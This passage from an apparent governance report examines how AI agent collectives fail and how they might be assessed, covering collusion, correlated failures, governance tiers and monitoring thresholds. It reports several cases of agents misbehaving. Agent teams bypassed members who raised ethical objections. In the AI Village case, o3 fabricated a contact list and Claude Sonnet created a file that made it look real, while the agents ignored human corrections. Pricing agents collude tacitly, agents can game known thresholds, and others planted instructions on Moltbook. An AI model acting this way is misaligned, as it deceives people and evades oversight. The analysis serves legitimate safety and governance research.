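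The best-known catalogue of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *AgentRadio* (2026), they annotated about 1,600 records from seven popular systems, identified 14 kinds of failure, and found that teams often gained very little on standard benchmarks. The failures fall into three groups:

- Design failures include agents that ignore their task or role.
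- Misalignment between agents includes communication breakdowns and conflicting objectives.
- Verification failures include poor checks on the final result.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the study, notes that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve these problems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also predicted that better models alone would not solve them. The systems they examined are now old, so the catalogue is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they occur.

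### Biases that appear only in a population

A population can also develop habits that its members don't show when researchers test them alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a population.

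With three of the four models, all agents had settled on the same letter by about the 15th round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent tried only to match its current partner, so none had an incentive to establish a population-wide convention.

Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference on their first move, when their memory was empty. The researchers traced the bias in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. After one history of two failed rounds, agents picked M 84.8% of the time. With M and Q swapped throughout that history, an unbiased agent would have picked Q just as often, but these agents picked it only 45.1% of the time.

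The bias was therefore already present in how each agent responded to its memory. It did not appear when an agent was tested with an empty memory, but testing with many different memories could have revealed it. The experiment shows that a population can amplify tendencies that are not visible in a simple test of one member. This is a weaker claim than saying the bias belongs only to the group.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the letter the population had not adopted. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched to it. The number required varied widely with the model and the letter. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama 2 and 3, so these thresholds also describe older models.

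### Coordination beyond the sum of the parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl tried to measure whether a group contains information that its members don't have individually. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them raised their guesses after hearing "too low", the total overshot, so they needed to respond differently from one another.

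One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and I is mutual information, as in the formula for empowerment. The measure takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error and subtracts how well each agent's guess separately predicts that next error. A positive result means the group's current error is a better predictor than the agents' guesses are when their separate contributions are added up. A negative result doesn't rule out that the group's error holds predictive information missing from the individual guesses, because information shared by several agents is subtracted several times.

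Across 600 groups, the combined tests gave strong evidence of this kind of coordination. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% that chance alone would normally produce. The measure is therefore hard to use for diagnosing a single group.

Prompting the agents to think about one another stabilised the groups but didn't significantly change how often they succeeded. Riedl also didn't compare the groups with a single agent, which could find the target quickly by halving the range after each guess. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such measures before claiming that a team is more than the sum of its parts. That would make the claims more precise, but a team can show this kind of coordination on a task that one agent would do better.

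### The ethics of AI organisations

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents follow a developer's rules of behaviour as well as single agents do. In ten tasks based on real cases of US agencies taking action against companies, an AI consultancy advised clients on problems such as increasing a bank's profits. In two more tasks, an AI software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

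With Claude Opus 4.1, teams achieved more of the business goals but scored lower on ethics. People who rated a sample of the consultancy proposals gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' work 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 22% of the gap arose because single agents refused jobs more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. The rest remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

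Dividing the task seems to have led some agents to overlook ethical constraints. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the constraints. When some agents objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. In the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though its own algorithm was more balanced.

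With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. The teams' business advantage also almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The researchers found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. All these models date from 2025. The experiment shows that good behaviour in a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a team, but not that teams are generally worse.

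### Which dimensions the experiments measure

Most of these experiments measure success at a task. Success is evidence about goal complexity only when the task requires the system to plan and balance several subgoals, and evidence about generality only when the tasks cover different domains.

| Experiment | What it measures | Dimension it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Pappu and colleagues | Correct rankings and answers | Generality, weakly, because the members knew different things |
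| Kim and colleagues | Tasks completed in six areas | Goal complexity, indirectly |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi; *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | Correct answers | None |
| Dylan and colleagues; *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* | Short tasks completed | Goal complexity, weakly |
| Wang and colleagues; Samway and colleagues; *Evolving Agent Teams* | Results on long technical tasks | Goal complexity and long-term planning, indirectly |
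| *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* | Cost of the chosen plan | Goal complexity, indirectly |
| *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* | Tokens used | None |
| Ashery and colleagues | Which convention a population adopts | None |
| *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* | Information in the group's behaviour | None, though it bears on whether a group acts as a unit |
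| Shen and colleagues | Business results and ethics | Goal complexity and goal persistence, indirectly |

The strongest evidence that a team can exceed its best member concerns goal complexity. On the proof-writing task in Wang and colleagues' study, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Writing a long proof involves many interdependent subgoals, so the teams' advantage is probably more than speed. But the result doesn't establish a higher level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because a team can do better on a task without pursuing a more complex kind of goal.

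Shen and colleagues' results suggest that teams may be less agentic than single agents in one respect and more agentic in another. A team that forgets an ethical constraint is balancing fewer considerations than a single agent that remembers it, which suggests lower goal complexity. But a team that carries on after some members refuse is harder to stop by refusal than a single agent is, which resembles the goal persistence that Boddy and Joseph want to regulate.

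None of the experiments directly measures autonomy, directness of impact, efficacy or underspecification. This is partly because researchers try to make the comparison fair by giving the team and the single agent the same tools and the same request, and usually letting both work without human help. Directness, autonomy and the underspecification of the request are then the same for both. Most of the work also takes place in test environments that researchers can reset, where efficacy can't exceed E.3.

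Such experiments can't detect whether a team gains power by combining its members' permissions, as when one agent can read invoices and another can pay them. To test for this, researchers could give each member different tools and compare what the team could change with what each member could change alone. Measuring autonomy would require a different experiment, such as Feng and colleagues' procedure, which adds user involvement until an agent succeeds often enough. Researchers could run it on the whole team and on each member, and record whether the help came from a person or another agent.

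The 12-hour tasks come closest to testing long-term planning, but each team kept the same members throughout. An experiment could replace every member of a team halfway through a task and compare the team with a single agent that had its memory erased and received the same notes. If the team did better, the notes alone would not explain the difference.

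## Risks of collectives that single-system scores leave out

Even an accurate profile of a whole collective can miss much of its risk. The frameworks' dimensions describe what a system can do and how freely it does it, but include little about how a collective's members affect one another. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should test for, but Nugteren points out that testing models separately can't detect behaviour that arises only when they interact. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls for evaluations that involve several agents at once.

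### A test for a missing dimension

A framework leaves out a risk-relevant property if there could be two collectives such that:

1. They score alike on every existing dimension.
2. They differ in the property.
3. That difference makes one of them riskier, with everything else equal.

Coarse levels can make this test misleading. Two collectives at E.4 might differ greatly in how much damage they could do, but finer levels of efficacy would distinguish them. A property should count as missing only if it would still matter when the existing levels were as fine as possible.

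The test is also easy to pass. Two teams might differ only in whether their owner keeps backups. The team without backups is riskier, but nobody would call backups a dimension of agenticness. Passing the test therefore shows only that a profile omits something relevant to risk, which may not belong in the profile.

### Members that fail together

Suppose two supermarket chains each have 40 stores, and each store has an AI agent that orders its stock. An agent whose store runs short can ask the others for their surplus. In both chains, each agent makes a serious ordering mistake in one week out of 20. One chain's agents are copies of a single model that work from the same forecast, and they all make the mistake in the same week. In the other chain, the mistakes are independent.

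Both chains average two bad orders a week. In the first, all 40 stores run short together two or three times a year, and no store then has surplus to send to the others. In the second, eight or more stores would run short in the same week only about once in 27 years. Efficacy doesn't capture this difference, because both groups of agents can order the same goods in the same quantities.

Real collectives usually fall between these extremes, since models' errors are correlated but not identical. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call similarity between agents "model monoculture" in their framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They suggest that an organisation check which of its agents share a base model, training data or prompting strategy. It can't easily check other companies' agents, because it may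 not know which models they use.

Differences between members also create risks. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Two copies of one model with the same instructions would be less likely to disagree in this way. Neither a high nor a low similarity score would therefore show that a collective is safe, and an assessor would have to judge whether failures from similarity or from difference matter more for the job.

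### Who is connected to whom

Two publishers could each use 21 agents to compile an encyclopedia. One lets every agent message every other, while the other arranges its agents in a line of three groups of seven, with a single link between neighbouring groups. The two collectives can still have the same profile, because their agents have the same tools and produce the same kind of book.

If an agent at the first publisher invents a fact, it can pass it directly to 20 others. An agent at the second can reach only six or seven directly. Errors are also easier to contain at the second publisher, where cutting one link isolates a group at either end of the line. Separating seven agents from the other 14 at the first publisher would require cutting 98 links. However, corrections also spread more slowly at the second publisher because its agents have fewer links.

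AI systems in a collective can spread errors through shared files as well as messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using agents from different developers was not enough to prevent the error. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, might have prevented it.

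Some changes to connections alter a profile, as when a technician's screen replaces a direct link to the valves in the waterworks example. Other changes, such as reordering the agents in the credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, affect only what the collective decides, and existing dimensions cannot capture them.

### Who can join

Two collectives whose agents have identical scores can carry different risks if their rules for admitting members differ. For example, two freight exchanges might each have the same 30 agents bidding for deliveries, with the same scores, on the day they are assessed. One exchange admits only hauliers whose owners it has checked, while the other lets anyone register an agent. On the open exchange, one person could register 50 more agents and have them recommend one another until a dishonest haulier looked reliable.

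Reid and colleagues cite evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. One person can own many agents without committing fraud, so the number of agents that agree on something is weak evidence of how many people do. Another assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in the network's posts.

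A profile also goes out of date sooner when the collective is open. A scorer can handle a changing team by scoring the largest team its orchestrator has permission to create, but an exchange that anyone can join has no such limit. An agent with new tools could join an hour after the assessment and raise the collective's efficacy.

A collective can become open without its owner noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may still believe it governs every agent in its customer-service system after some customers have begun to send their own agents. The company's agents then deal with agents that the company neither chose nor tested.

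### Conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,400 for one day. If the rival then matches the cut and both prices stay low, the first station earns €400 more on the first day and €400 less on every later day than if it had kept its price high. Pricing agents that have learned this pattern can keep prices high just by watching what the others charge.

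Something like this may already have happened with older pricing software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing, even though the programs had no explicit way to communicate.

A scorer who measured efficacy by what the agents actually do might rate colluding stations higher than competing ones, because colluding stations move prices further. But if efficacy covers the options open to the agents, as empowerment does, both groups score the same, because competing stations could charge the same high prices. Under that definition, collusion passes the test for a missing dimension.

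Pierucci and colleagues emphasise that each agent in such a market may be doing what its owner asked, so an audit of one agent finds nothing wrong. Whether the joint behaviour is a failure depends on the setting. For example, ambulance dispatch agents should divide up calls, but competing sellers that divide up customers may be breaking the law. Darius and colleagues argue more generally that assessors should judge systemic effects across the whole system and against its purpose. A record would therefore need to include how the members coordinate and whether the rules allow it.

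Single-system scores can also miss conflict between agents. Two groups of agents with the same powers might manage identical fisheries, one keeping to a fair share and the other racing to catch whatever remains. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, populations of language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Each agent had a reason to take more, and one agent's restraint would only have left more for the others.

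### The seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They describe the factors as largely independent of the agents' exact incentives, and warn that the list may be incomplete and the factors can overlap. The last column of the table compares each factor with the dimensions of the existing frameworks.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Covered by an existing dimension? |
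|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | No |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the group's behaviour | Only if the change affects what the group can do |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to use, favours undesirable behaviour | The process is not, but some of its results are |
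| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and become unpredictable | No |
| Commitment problems | Agents can't make credible promises or build trust, and so miss mutual gains | Mostly not |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together acquire new goals or capabilities | Mostly, if the scorer assesses the whole collective |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new threats and new vulnerabilities | The threats partly, the vulnerabilities not |

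Emergent agency is the easiest of these risks to capture with existing dimensions. A scorer who assesses the whole group can record a new ability under efficacy or generality and a new goal under goal complexity. The scores don't measure whether the new goal is bad, but this is also true of scores for a single system.

A group of AI systems can become unstable because its members adapt well. Scoring each system's adaptability, which Shavit and colleagues count as a component of agenticness, can therefore miss destabilising dynamics. Suppose the agents of 10,000 households all switch to whichever of two electricity suppliers is cheaper. The sudden demand forces that supplier to buy expensive extra power and raise its price, so the agents all switch back. Each agent responds sensibly to every new price, but their combined switching leaves the suppliers unable to plan from one week to the next.

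Selection pressures act over time, so a profile made on a single day can't record them. If hauliers keep the bidding agents that win the most contracts, they may end up with the agents that bluff best, though none of the hauliers wanted that. Some results of selection could later appear in a score. For example, if the surviving agents are unusually persistent, Boddy and Joseph's framework would register that as goal persistence.

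Single-system scores also cover commitment problems only in part. An agent that keeps a mistaken promise whatever the consequences may score high on Boddy and Joseph's preference rigidity. But no framework measures whether two agents can rely on each other's promises, which depends partly on contracts, reputations and penalties outside the agents.

Efficacy and the number of members capture part of the security risk that a group of agents poses to others. No dimension measures how easily an outsider could mislead or take over the group, even though a group with high efficacy is more dangerous when outsiders can redirect it.

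Hammond and colleagues place correlated failures among similar agents under network effects, so similarity and connections both belong under that heading. Open membership has no heading of its own, but it makes trust and security harder to maintain. Conflict and collusion are failures that the seven factors can cause.

### Australia's three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the rules that bind the agents. A deployment's tier depends on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share, so one connection to an unknown agent can move the deployment into the highest tier.

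| Tier | Example | What people would test or monitor | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One insurer's agents process its claims | The assembled system, including its response to deliberately introduced faults | The insurer |
| Federated governance | Several sellers' pricing agents share a marketplace | Joint behaviour in a shared test environment, and prices that move together | Each seller for its own agent, and the marketplace or a joint agreement for the whole |
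| Open environments | A company's agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | The company's own agent against hostile partners, and ideally the whole population | The company for its own agent, and voluntary standards groups for shared infrastructure |

An organisation using the framework identifies its tier, looks up the conditions that make failures more likely, and chooses from a list of controls that either prevent each failure or limit the damage. Reid and colleagues leave the choice to the organisation, because a small mistake in a travel booking doesn't justify the same expense as one in a power grid. The framework doesn't produce an overall risk score.

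The federated and open tiers differ in whether agreed rules bind all members, regardless of who can join. An open-source software project that accepts contributions from anyone's agent belongs in the federated tier if its licence and review rules bind all contributors. Two companies whose agents deal only with each other, without any agreed rules, would be in the open tier even though their membership is fixed. A record therefore needs separate entries for who can join and what rules apply.

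Assigning responsibility is especially important for collusion, which usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude. A seller has little reason to look for evidence that its agent is keeping prices high. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplace agreements to require every seller to monitor its agent, while the marketplace watches for suspicious patterns across all sellers. In open environments nobody can impose such a requirement, and the infrastructure to monitor the whole population of agents doesn't exist yet.

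Testing is difficult even when one organisation controls every agent, because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the agents adapt during the test. However, industry consultations for the framework found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected their agents deliberately except in coding, so most can probably start with the lowest tier's controls.

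### The memo on principles and thresholds

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) introduces a memo titled *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It grew out of a workshop in Paris that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for 40 experts. The memo is mainly about systems that different organisations develop and operate, and sets out five areas for action:

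- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries, so that investigators can trace their actions.
- Evaluate how agents behave around other systems, including whether they come into conflict, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise good behaviour through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

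Evaluation and monitoring would produce most of the measurements, and they would apply to interacting systems rather than single models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* takes the same position on "red lines", meaning limits that AI systems must never cross. It argues that observers must watch groups of agents as well as individual models for signs of an approaching red line, because each agent's action can look harmless by itself.

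Choosing a threshold for a group is hard. A marketplace could suspend automatic pricing whenever 80% of sellers raise their prices within an hour. That might catch collusion, but a sudden rise in wholesale costs would also trigger it. Reid and colleagues note that agents may learn to stay just below a threshold they know about, and recommend hiding the trigger conditions when agents share a limited resource. But sellers could reasonably object to being penalised under a rule they cannot read. As a compromise, the marketplace could publish the kind of behaviour that triggers a suspension and disclose the exact figure only to auditors.

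Under the memo, developers, deployers, evaluators, policymakers and regulators would have to work together, but who would do what is left open. *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar, raises the question of which of them are best placed to carry out each action. The Australian framework is more specific about this because it starts from who controls which agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing agents' risks, and spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

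Even good records won't always show which agent was at fault. In research by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, advanced AI correctly identified the agent that had caused a team's failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the decisive step in 14.2%. When agents only follow each other's prices, there may be no decisive step. Assigning duties in advance is therefore safer, because someone then has to act even if nobody can prove which agent caused the harm.

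### Do these properties belong in the profile?

One objection to adding these properties is that they aren't degrees of agency. Replacing 40 different ordering agents with 40 copies of one model doesn't make a supermarket's collective any better at pursuing goals, or any freer to pursue them. The same is true of opening a freight exchange to new members. These changes affect what could go wrong, and organisations already have risk assessments for that. If the profile included everything relevant to risk, it would have to include backups, and it would no longer measure agenticness.

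Agenticness profiles are meant to guide oversight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already include the stakes of an agent's environment in efficacy. If two collectives have the same profile but one needs much closer supervision, a regulator who relies on the profile will supervise one too closely or the other too loosely.

This is a good reason to show the regulator the missing properties, but not to call them agenticness. Doctors need to know both a patient's temperature and blood pressure, but that doesn't make blood pressure a kind of temperature. Mixing the two sets of entries would also make the profile harder to use. For example, a developer who replaced half of a team's models with different ones might appear to have made the team less agentic, even though it would still do the same work without supervision.

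Coordination among the members is the hardest property to classify. A group pursues goals less effectively when its members undo one another's work, so how far they act as a unit may be part of the group's agenticness. The prediction test of Jørgensen and colleagues could help measure this. But a group can act as a unit for good or bad purposes, so whether its coordination amounts to collusion would still belong in the risk assessment.

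A collective's agentic profile and its list of collective properties are probably best kept in one record. Otherwise, a regulator, insurer or business partner might receive the scores without the warnings.

### A combined record for an irrigation cooperative

Suppose 30 farms in a dry valley share a reservoir. Each farm has an AI agent that buys and sells water on the cooperative's exchange and opens the farm's own irrigation gate. A manager monitors the system, and can stop trading or close any gate. The cooperative's record might look like this, with invented figures:

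| Entry | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The 30 agents and their permissions; the farmers, the manager and the reservoir are outside | Cooperative |
| Autonomy | A.4: the agents trade and irrigate alone, and the manager can step in | Independent evaluator |
| Efficacy | E.4: the agents move real water, and mistakes can ruin a season's crops | Independent evaluator |
| Goal complexity | GC.0 for the group, which has no common goal; up to GC.3 for its members | Independent evaluator |
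| Generality | G.2: water trading and irrigation | Independent evaluator |
| Other dimensions | No person stands between a purchase and an open gate; farmers specify only crops and a budget; agents plan one season ahead | Independent evaluator |
| Number and speed | 30 agents, up to 200 trades an hour in total | Cooperative |
| Similarity | 24 agents use one model and all 30 use one rain forecast; a false forecast made 26 overwater in a test | Farms and evaluator |
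| Connections | All trades go through one exchange; no private messages | Cooperative |
| Membership and rules | Any farm in the valley may join, with one agent each, if it signs the trading rules | Cooperative |
| Conflict and collusion | In 20 simulated droughts, the agents emptied the reservoir three times, and large sellers held back water twice | Independent evaluator |
| Information and promises | Upstream farms learn the water level a day early; sales become final after two hours | Cooperative |
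| Changes over time | Prices swing after each new forecast; farmers tend to copy the neighbour whose agent earns most | Cooperative |
| Security | One deliberately hostile agent took part in a test; only the manager and regulator see the details | Independent evaluator |
| Limits and duties | Trading stops if the reservoir falls by 3% in a day; the manager must investigate | Cooperative and regulator |

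A regulator who saw only the scores might require the manager to watch the gates at all times. The other entries show that most of the danger comes from the shared forecast and the incentive to use water before a neighbour does. A second forecast and a daily water limit for each farm would probably help more than extra watching. A neighbouring valley with the same scores could need less supervision if its farms used several models and drew on separate wells.

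An outside registry could hold such a record. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want such registries to store an "agent profile" for each agent, covering its underlying models and evaluations, the person or organisation it acts for, and what it has permission to do. This profile is closer to an identity document than to a set of agenticness scores. The registry could link the irrigation agents' profiles to the cooperative's record, and release sensitive details only when a transaction or an investigation required them.

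Hadfield and colleagues also propose "model deployment cards", regular reports by AI companies on how their models behave in use. The cards could cover how the companies' own agents coordinate, including attempts to collude. The cooperative could similarly update its record every quarter, and sooner if a new model spread among the farms. If the last six farms adopted the common model, every agenticness score might stay the same, but the evaluator would need to repeat the forecast test.

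A record this long would be excessive for five agents that arrange meetings in one office. The boundary, the scores and a note of who can switch the agents off may be enough, at least until they start booking meetings with other companies' agents.
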